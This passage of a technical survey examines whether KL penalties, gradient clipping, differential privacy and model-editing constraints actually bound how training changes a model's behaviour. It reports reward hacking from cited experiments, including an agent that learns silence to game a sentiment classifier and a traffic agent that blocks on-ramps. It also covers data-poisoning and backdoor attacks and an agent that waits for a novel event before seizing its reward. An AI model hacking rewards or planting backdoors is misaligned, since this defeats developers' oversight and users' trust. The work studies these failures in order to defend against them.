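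The penalty works under more favourable assumptions. If V and the error X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Independence matters a great deal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is inside it. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of V. Yet selecting answers for very high scores brings the average of V back to zero, because a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with an error of five standard deviations than from an answer whose V is ten standard deviations above average.

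To test whether rewards are light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so hacking the reward this way would require a large divergence for little gain. But earlier research had found that true quality falls when training optimizes a learned reward too strongly, which should not happen if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked.

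A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed case, but it can introduce other errors. For example, if developers clip the profits that a trading agent is supposed to maximize, the agent has no incentive to prefer a moderate loss to a ruinous one. The theorems also show only that bad policies exist near the reference model, and training may not find them.

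### A reference model that only imitates

The argument from small steps needs an acceptable starting point (premise 4). For language models, the starting point is an approximation, because developers first train the model to imitate human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether a policy that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the people it imitates.

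Keeping a policy close to an imitator of a trusted person does not, in general, keep it close to the person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which imitation training tries to reduce, is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence to the imitator, but its KL divergence to the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

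Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person, each written as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and predicts reward-maximizing behaviour from then on. Both fit the data from before the event equally well. If the second program is 100 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward for the rest of its existence, with a total penalty of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action.

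More training data hardly helps. It makes the ideal imitator more accurate, but the agent's penalty rises only because the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

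The theorem implies disaster only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. Real language models also only roughly resemble the ideal imitator. But a limit on total variation would be worse than one on KL divergence. Even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, the best policy under a total variation limit makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, and these can include actions that the reference would never take. A finite KL divergence rules out those actions.

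To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference model. The agent earned reward when a classifier found positive sentiment in the student's replies. A constant penalty was hard to tune because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the policy, totalling 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

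When the agent playing the teacher could diverge from the reference model by up to 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier rated each one as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model, Mixtral, also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the reference model above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

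When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget was the same, agents with a 10-nat budget were silent about as often as before, and those with a 20-nat budget were silent more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer with silence in even that share of real conversations, and infer that the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the idea that a model can adopt a simple, unhuman habit and incur the penalty for it only once. It does not confirm the whole theory, which says that behaviour is simple because it maximizes the reward. Silence would be simple whether or not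 it maximized the reward.

Good behaviour in ordinary samples is therefore weak evidence for premise 4. To keep a harmful event below 1% with a budget of 0.082 nats, a developer needs a reference model that produces it less than once in a million responses. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about three million samples without a failure. The samples must also come from the situations the model will meet in use, and nobody can sample from situations that have not yet arisen.

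Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the set contains the true description of the person, any policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the person. Developers can make that condition as probable as they like by choosing a stricter setting. The agent then asks for help more often, though these requests still become rare over time.

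This would repair premise 4 for actions the person would never take. But Cohen and colleagues did not know how to compute such an imitator in practice, so they could not test it. The method could also stop an agent from doing useful things that no person would think of.

### Penalties on the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the reference policy but measure distance from it differently. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and they define reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely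 while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

One proposal changes the standard penalty in two ways. First, it compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies encounter over time, instead of only the choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Second, it replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, the average of (ratio − 1)² under the reference, where the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one. This penalizes large ratios much more heavily. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred requires a χ² divergence of about 100. With a limit of 0.1, the probability could rise only to about one in 3,000, which is still a 300-fold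 increase.

If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. With ρ at 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the χ² divergence were 4, the bound would be −0.25 and would no longer exclude a loss. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general.

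Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives true rewards, with higher values better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
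| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the policy did much worse than the reference in all five cases. The ordinary KL penalty prevented most of that damage, but it did not really improve on the reference for glucose or the pandemic. The χ² penalty did better in all five cases. These figures are medians over five runs at the best value of the coefficient, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A developer would have to guess the coefficient, though the new penalties also did well over a wider range of values.

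For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the occupancy measure and the action distribution are equivalent, so the small advantage in the last row comes from χ² alone. The choice between them should matter more for agents that use tools over many turns, where small changes in action can lead to very different situations. But training has to estimate the occupancy divergence with a second neural network, while the theorem assumes the exact value. The theorem also covers only the average true reward, and a developer needs to know ρ to apply it.

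### Verifiable rewards and safety drift

A more optimistic reply is that some rewards give a model little reason to become less safe. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Let g be the chance that a given line of reasoning succeeds and s the chance that it is safe. They show that, for a given prompt, moving from the reference model to π* changes average safety by

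covariance of s and exp(g/β) / average of exp(g/β),

with both quantities calculated under the reference model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If they are not, the change is at most √χ², where χ² is the divergence of π* from the reference model.

This worst-case bound is less reassuring than it seems. At the small values of β in this research, π* gives almost no wrong answers. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the χ² divergence is then about 1 and the bound allows safety to change by 1, the whole range from always safe to never safe. If the model solves it 90% of the time, the bound is still 0.33. The theory also assumes that training reaches π* separately on every prompt. But all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can change how a model responds to a harmful request that isn't in the training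 data.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the experiments. Cho and colleagues gave 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks to models before and after training. On average, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered a harmfulness score by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. Two models that other developers had fine-tuned on worked solutions became clearly less safe. Their score rose by 0.83 and their share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points.

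The results differed between models, however. One mathematics model gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, before reinforcement learning and to 38% afterwards. This drop lowers the average, but the model is still unsafe. A 32-billion-parameter model that began with much better safeguards went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same prompts, a rise well beyond the standard errors of about one point. Its results changed little on the other four benchmarks. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because the two fine-tuned models learned much more. They solved 53% and 60% of a set of competition problems, while the reinforcement-learning model of the same size solved 17%, up from 13%.

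The KL penalty cannot explain much of the good results either. Cho and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At 0.0001, a gain of 0.01 in reward offsets the penalty for 100 nats of divergence. The nature of the reward and the models' training on their own answers are more plausible explanations.

### Training without the penalty

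Several developers have removed the penalty. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent tasks, the model's developers dropped the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The β of 2 in the report's formula is a cut-off for mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them, not a penalty weight. Lambert adds that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi K2 and K3 models have neither a penalty nor a reference model. He also shows a run with the penalty weight set to zero in which the reward climbed steadily while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, and he calls this pattern healthy.

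*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) describes a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. Training runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0). It relies instead on DPPO's limit on divergence from the policy that generated the data, more precise arithmetic, larger groups of answers and more reliable test machines. Lambert thinks drift from the data-generating policy is now the main cause of failure in long tool-use tasks, more than drift from the starting model.

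*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training runs without a penalty easily collapsed and that a very small one (β = 0.0001) prevented this. The model still hacked its reward. It left out the observations it was supposed to write down, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded its answers with empty tags.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a model to write database queries, used the penalty only at the start. Without the penalty, the entropy (variety) of the model's answers fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. Accuracy kept rising when β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) kept a much stronger penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1 for almost all its applications.

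A developer can also keep β constant and move the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy worked better against reward hacking than either a fixed β or lowering β over time. If each round reaches its best policy, however, ten rounds give the same result as keeping the original reference and dividing β by ten. The effective penalty for moving away from the original model therefore weakens with each round, even though β stays the same.

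These developers cite reward, accuracy, variety and stable training as their reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty. A tiny or temporary penalty can be enough for those purposes, but at β = 0.0001 it does very little to limit changes in behaviour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at zero the objective does not refer to the base model at all, which makes it easier for training to erase earlier abilities. GLM-5's developers try to recover skills afterwards that later training stages had weakened. Their last stage teaches the model to match its own earlier versions on the tasks each had trained for. This would restore safe behaviour only to the extent that those tasks exercise it.

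## Clipping gradients and updates

Clipping shortens any vector that exceeds a set length, and it needs no reference model. Apart from PPO's ratio clipping, three practices share the name. Developers clip the gradient of a whole batch to prevent sudden large steps. To protect the privacy of training data, they clip each example's gradient separately and add random noise. In federated learning, where many devices train one model together, a server clips the update that each device sends. Only the privacy method comes with a proof about how the finished model behaves, and the proof requires the noise as well as the clipping.

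### Clipping the whole gradient

Gradient clipping comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence by applying the same weights at every position. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) explains that this repetition makes the gradient contain a product of many similar matrices, which can explode or shrink towards zero. For example, suppose a network starts with the value 1 and multiplies it by a single weight w at each of 50 positions. The gradient of the result with respect to w is 50w⁴⁹, which is about 0.29 if w is 0.9 and about 5,300 if w is 1.1.

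They pictured the training loss as a wide valley with one steep wall. A gradient step that starts on the wall is so long that it can throw the model out of the valley and disrupt what it has learned. Their remedy is to replace the gradient g with

g × c/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold c.

The shortened step keeps its direction and leaves the model near the steep wall in the loss surface, where the loss is smoother and training can continue. Mikolov had earlier clipped each component of the gradient separately, which can change its direction. Pascanu and colleagues suggest choosing the clipping threshold c based on the average gradient norm over many updates.

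Under plain gradient descent, a step is the learning rate η times the gradient, so clipping the gradient's Euclidean norm to at most c limits the step's length to ηc. With η at 0.01 and c at 1, no step can move the weights by more than 0.01. This limit applies only to single steps, so 10,000 steps in one direction could move the weights by 100. Clipping also keeps the gradient's direction, so a batch of harmful examples still moves the weights the same way, only more slowly.

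Pascanu and colleagues found that clipping generally lowered the error on both training and test data. On MuseData, a collection of music, the training loss fell from 8.25 to 6.54 and the test loss from 7.11 to 7.00. They concluded that clipping "solves an optimization issue and does not act as a regularizer". Clipping improved the fit to the training data, which a regularizer usually worsens.

### Why Adam removes the limit

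Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam moves each weight by η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The full formula also includes a correction that matters early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, m and √v both become 100 times smaller and the step stays the same. So if training clips every gradient, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 has almost no effect on the steps.

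Under Adam, a weight whose gradient stays constant moves by η at each step, whether that gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. Suppose a model has a billion weights and η is 0.00001. If every weight moves by η, the step has a length of about 0.32. With plain gradient descent and the same η, a clipping threshold of 1 would limit the step's length to 0.00001, so Adam's step is more than 30,000 times as long. Anyone who treats the clipping threshold as a limit on step size under Adam is relying on a limit that the method does not enforce, so premise 1 fails.

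Adam itself limits how far a weight can move in one step. With the usual settings of 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, and ignoring weight decay, the limit is about 7.3η, where η is the learning rate. The clipping threshold does not affect this limit.

Clipping is still useful with Adam because it reduces the effect of a spike. If gradients usually have a norm of 0.5 and one has a norm of 50, the spike dominates Adam's running average of gradients (m) for dozens of steps. It also inflates the running average of squared gradients (v) for thousands, which makes later steps too short. A threshold of 1 prevents most of this, which helps keep training stable.

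### Clipping each example and adding noise

Clipping the average gradient does not stop one example from controlling a step. Suppose 99 examples in a batch have gradients of length 1 in the same direction, and one has a gradient of length 1,000 at right angles to them. The average has a length of about 10 and points nearly in the direction of the outlier. Clipping it to length 1 doesn't change that direction. If training instead clips each gradient to length 1 before averaging, the outlier contributes 0.01 to the average and the other 99 examples together contribute 0.99.

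Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, clip gradients in this way. Their method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

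The probabilities come from the random choices made during training. If ε and δ are small, someone who inspects the finished weights can learn very little about whether a particular example was in the data.

Each step of DP-SGD works as follows.

1. It draws a random group of examples, including each one with a small probability q.
2. It computes a gradient g for each example and divides it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that none is longer than C.
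3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every component of the sum, with a standard deviation of σC.
4. It divides the result by the expected group size and takes a step.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example shifts the sum by at most C, and the noise hides this shift. The noisy sums with and without the example follow two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. When σ is 4, they are at most a quarter of a standard deviation apart. One standard deviation from the first curve's centre, in the direction of the second, the second curve is at most 1.24 times as high as the first. At four standard deviations the ratio can reach 2.6, and it keeps growing further out. The term δ allows for these rare extreme values.

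Each step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Abadi and colleagues track the total with a method they call the moments accountant, and prove that ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T over T steps. With q at 0.01, σ at 4 and δ at 0.00001, 10,000 steps give an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34. Since the total covers every step, the guarantee applies to the whole training run, as premise 3 requires.

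The guarantee does not come from taking small steps, since the noise makes each step much longer. In a model with a billion weights, σ = 4 and C = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 126,000, while the clipped gradients of 10,000 examples add up to a length of at most 10,000. The noise points in a random direction, however, and partly cancels out over many steps.

For the same reason, the privacy guarantee still holds with Adam. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) notes that developers can feed the clipped and noisy gradients to Adam instead of using them directly. Adam rescales the step, but it uses only gradients that already hide each example's contribution, so its calculations cannot reveal more about the data.

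Clipping without added noise has no formal privacy guarantee, as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) note in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. Removing an example would still change the weights, even if only slightly, and somebody who knew the rest of the data and the random choices could detect the change. They found that earlier poisoning attacks, which plant harmful examples in the training data, worked poorly against clipped training, but that poisoned examples with smaller gradients could still have a strong effect.

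### From one example to several

S can be any set of models, such as all those that comply with a certain dangerous request more than 1% of the time, so the guarantee covers behaviour that nobody has thought to test. It also covers the removal of several examples. If δ is zero, removing one example changes the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing k examples changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε).

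For ten examples and an ε of 0.1, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. If training without the ten examples would produce an unacceptable model once in a million runs, training with them would do so at most 2.7 times in a million. With an ε of 1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the bound rises to 2.2%. An ε of 1 gives a single person a respectable privacy guarantee but provides little protection against ten coordinated examples.

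DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, so δ is never zero. Jagielski and colleagues give the general form, in which the probability can also rise by

δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ten examples and a δ of 0.00001, this adds about 0.00016 when ε is 0.1. The one-in-a-million outcome could then occur about 166 times in a million runs instead of 2.7. When ε is 1, the extra term is about 13% and the total bound is 15%. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below one divided by the number of training examples. To limit very rare outcomes, a developer would also need a δ well below their probability.

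Real protection could be much better than these bounds, which assume the worst possible data. Jagielski and colleagues tested this by training models repeatedly, with and without k poisoned examples. If some outcome is e^(kε′) times as common in one group of models as in the other, the true ε must be at least ε′, apart from the allowance for δ. For some common settings on standard benchmarks, the ε they could demonstrate was within a factor of about ten of the proven one, so the proofs overstate ε by at most that much in those cases. Because ε is in the exponent, a factor of ten is still the difference between 22,000 and 2.7 in the example above.

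### Protection against poisoned data

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the group guarantee to an attacker who can change k training examples. It defines a non-negative score that is lower the closer the trained model comes to the attacker's goal. If δ is zero, the attacker cannot reduce the expected score below e^(−kε) times its original value. To cut it to a tenth, the attacker must change at least 24 examples when ε is 0.1, and at least 3 when ε is 1.

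The theorem covers an attacker who knows the entire dataset and the training method but not the random noise. It applies to any private training method, though Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on two older ones, for simple models such as linear classifiers. Their attacks succeeded only after changing more examples than the theorem's minimum, so either the protection is stronger than the theorem guarantees or better attacks exist.

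DP-SGD can also help when its noise is too weak for a meaningful guarantee. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, so clipping reduces their influence more. In its experiments, DP-SGD with weak noise halved the loss of accuracy caused by randomly wrong labels. It also stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example to make a model misclassify a chosen image, and it increased the number of poisoned examples needed when the attacker could add several. It did little against the strongest attack on overall accuracy, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic. These results concern particular attacks, and an attacker can design new ones.

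A real guarantee lowers accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares private and ordinary fine-tuning on models including LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model. Private fine-tuning with an ε of 3 lowered its score from 0.901 to 0.753 on AG, a news-classification task, and from 0.795 to 0.462 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing on MNLI would score about a third. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered only about two percentage points on each task.

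Even an ε of 3 is far too large to protect against several examples, because the factor for ten examples is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Reducing ε to 0.1 would need much more noise, much more data or much less training.

Using differential privacy from the start of training does not remove the loss in performance. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained this way. Its tests detected no memorized training data, but the model performed worse than models trained without privacy. When only the fine-tuning is private, the guarantee covers the fine-tuning data but not what the model learned in pretraining.

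### Certificates against backdoors

In 2026, researchers used the same idea to produce certificates against backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and that a trigger in the input later activates. The certificates apply to a vote among many models trained with different random choices, and do not bound the weights that training can reach.

Suppose 95% of the models label an image as a cat and 5% as a dog. To overturn the majority, an attacker would have to raise the share of dog votes at least tenfold. If δ is zero, this requires e^(kε) to be at least 10, so the label is safe against any 23 changes to the training data when ε is 0.1, and against any 2 when ε is 1. A developer can estimate the vote shares only from a finite number of models, so the certificate also has a stated confidence level.

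*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) refines this calculation by using the smallest valid δ for every value of ε, instead of a single pair. It also adds noise to the test image, because the attacker can insert a trigger into it. The resulting certificate covers a limited number of added or removed training examples together with a limited change to the test image. The paper demonstrates it for DP-SGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

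The paper also corrects an error in a 2023 analysis of DP-SGD. Per-example clipping caps each example's contribution at C, so r examples can shift the sum by up to rC. The earlier proof assumed that the whole group could shift it by only C, which overstated the protection. Certifying a prediction takes a lot of computation because it requires training many models. The certificates weaken with more passes through the training data, and the added noise can lower accuracy.

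Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the data and add noise to the examples themselves instead of using DP-SGD. Because each sample is small, most models use few poisoned examples. On a version of MNIST with only two digits, where an attacker could alter 2% of the training images, they certified for more than 45% of test images that the models' vote was correct and that no permitted attack could change it. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could not certify any images at that level.

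This result covers only small changes to each image, and it required 10,000 models. Using that many is feasible for a digit classifier but not for a large language model. The classifier also outputs a single label from a short list, whereas a language model writes open-ended text. The certificates show that a guarantee against hidden behaviour is possible, but so far only for systems much simpler than those developers most want to protect.

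### Clipping updates in federated learning

In federated learning, devices such as phones train on their own data and send updates to a server, which averages them. A malicious participant can send an enormous update that outweighs all the others. To prevent this, the server can replace each update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M),

where M is the largest length it allows. If 30 devices with equal amounts of data take part in a round and M is 3, one device can move the average by at most 0.1.

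Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this with handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each. They selected 30 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s while working normally otherwise. In the main test of clipping, one attacker took part in every round and knew the limit M.

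In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the ordinary task. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise to the clipped updates helped. The attack also became less effective when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious.

The method depends on a limit that constrains attackers more than honest participants, and Sun and colleagues offered no general way to choose one. The noise in their experiments was too weak for a useful privacy guarantee, so the only evidence of protection was experimental. They also warned that a better attack might use updates as large as the limit allowed or be spread over several rounds. Later researchers planted unwanted behaviour in federated models with updates of ordinary size.

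### A few examples and the bulk of the data

Differential privacy comes closer to a behavioural guarantee than the other limits discussed so far. It covers any behaviour and the entire training run, and it remains valid when an attacker chooses the examples. But it only compares the model with one trained without those examples. If the remaining data would already produce a model that helps with dangerous requests, the guarantee does not make the trained model safe. The starting point for premise 4 therefore includes what the model learns from the remaining data, as well as the initial model.

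The number k must also include every affected example. If 500 documents repeat the same bad advice, removing the advice means removing all of them, so k is 500. With an ε of 0.1, the permitted factor is then e⁵⁰, which is too large to offer any protection. An attacker who poisoned 1% of a dataset of a million examples would control 10,000 of them.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example but lets a model learn what many examples have in common, since otherwise it could learn nothing useful. If millions of users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a differentially private model can still learn to flatter, even though each person's ratings make little difference. It can also learn a systematic error that comes from the instructions for human raters or from a reward model that scores every answer.

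## Locality constraints in model editing

Model editing changes one thing a model has learned, usually a single fact, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. A developer might use it to correct an outdated answer without retraining the model. Trust regions and clipping limit the size of an update, while locality constraints mainly limit its direction, to keep it away from directions that the model's other knowledge depends on. With one such method, AlphaEdit, the protected outputs change in practice despite a proof that they cannot, and the damage builds up over thousands of edits.

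### How a matrix stores a fact

The most widely studied methods edit one or a few weight matrices. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block that ends in a matrix W, and editing methods treat W as a lookup table. W takes a vector k, the key, which encodes the subject of the text, such as Michael Jordan, and outputs v = Wk, the value, which carries information about that subject to later layers. To make the model answer that Jordan plays baseball, these methods first use gradient descent to find a value v₁ that would produce this answer. They then change W so that Jordan's key k₁ gives v₁.

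The smallest change to W that achieves this is

Δ = r k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁), where r = v₁ − Wk₁.

For any other key k, the output then moves by r × (k₁ᵀk)/(k₁ᵀk₁). If k is at right angles to k₁, its output doesn't change. If k has the same length as k₁ and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, its output moves by a tenth of the change meant for Jordan. The smallest step is therefore not necessarily the most local one, because the side effects depend on where the other keys lie.

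### MEMIT's penalty on old keys

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, take the other keys into account. Their method, MEMIT, can insert many facts at once. The columns of K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and those of V₁ the desired values. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ × average of ‖Δk‖² over old keys k.

The first term fits the new facts. The second penalizes any change in the outputs for old keys. Nobody has a full list of a model's old keys, so MEMIT estimates the average from a sample of ordinary text. Setting the derivative to zero gives

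Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the change still needed and C is the average of kkᵀ over the sample. A typical λ is 15,000. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much.

With only one new fact, the edit given by this formula makes a fraction a/(1 + a) of the required change, where a = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁/λ. If the old keys rarely use the direction of k₁, a is large and the edit makes almost all of the change. If they use it heavily, a is small and the penalty blocks most of the change. The edit achieves 90% of the change when a is 9 and half when a is 1. Doubling λ lowers these figures to 82% and 33%, so stronger protection weakens the edit most for facts that overlap most with old knowledge.

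Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model recalled 97% of them, and its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Sequential editing is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, and the score on neighbouring facts declined continuously.

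### AlphaEdit's null-space constraint

MEMIT's protection is a penalty, so a hard enough edit can outweigh it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace it with a hard constraint. They collect old keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and look for directions that none of these keys use. Those directions form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest, so PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit applies ΔP instead of Δ, and the proof takes one line:

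(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀.

The old outputs stay exactly the same, however large Δ is. This also holds for any number of edits, because if each update leaves the outputs for K₀ unchanged, so does their sum. If the result held in practice, it would satisfy premise 3 without any limit on the number or length of the steps.

The same line shows that this guarantee can prevent the intended edit. If the key of the fact to edit is a combination of old keys, Pk₁ is also zero and the edit does nothing. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a milder version, in which the projection weakens an edit whose key partly overlaps with the old ones.

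Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits and MEMIT on 65.7%. Specificity, the usual name for a locality score, was 89.5% for the unedited model, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on both measures, but it still lowered specificity, which its theorem seems to protect, by more than 20 points.

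### Why the null space leaks

Part of the explanation is that the test questions involve keys outside the Wikipedia sample. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that the constraint also fails on the sample itself. There are so many old keys that together they use every direction, so the true null space contains only the zero vector, and projecting onto it would block every edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old keys use it, is below a small threshold. Fang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.01, and BetaEdit uses 0.02. With either value, PK₀ is small but not zero, so the proof no longer applies.

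Liu, Liu and Li measure the damage as knowledge leakage, the size of (W + Δ)K₀ − V₀, where V₀ holds the original outputs. Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. A plausible reason is that AlphaEdit dropped MEMIT's penalty on changes to old outputs, which applies in every direction, because the projection was supposed to make it unnecessary. AlphaEdit's objective therefore doesn't account for harm to old outputs in directions that are only nearly empty.

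Small leaks can add up quickly over many edits. Suppose the old keys have a component of 0.01 in a direction that the projection treats as empty, and each edit writes a change of length 1 along it. Each edit then shifts the old outputs by 0.01. After 2,000 edits, the total shift is 20 if all the changes point the same way, and about 0.45 (0.01 × √2,000) if they point in random directions. For an old output of length 1, a shift of 20 would be ruinous, and even 0.45 would be considerable.

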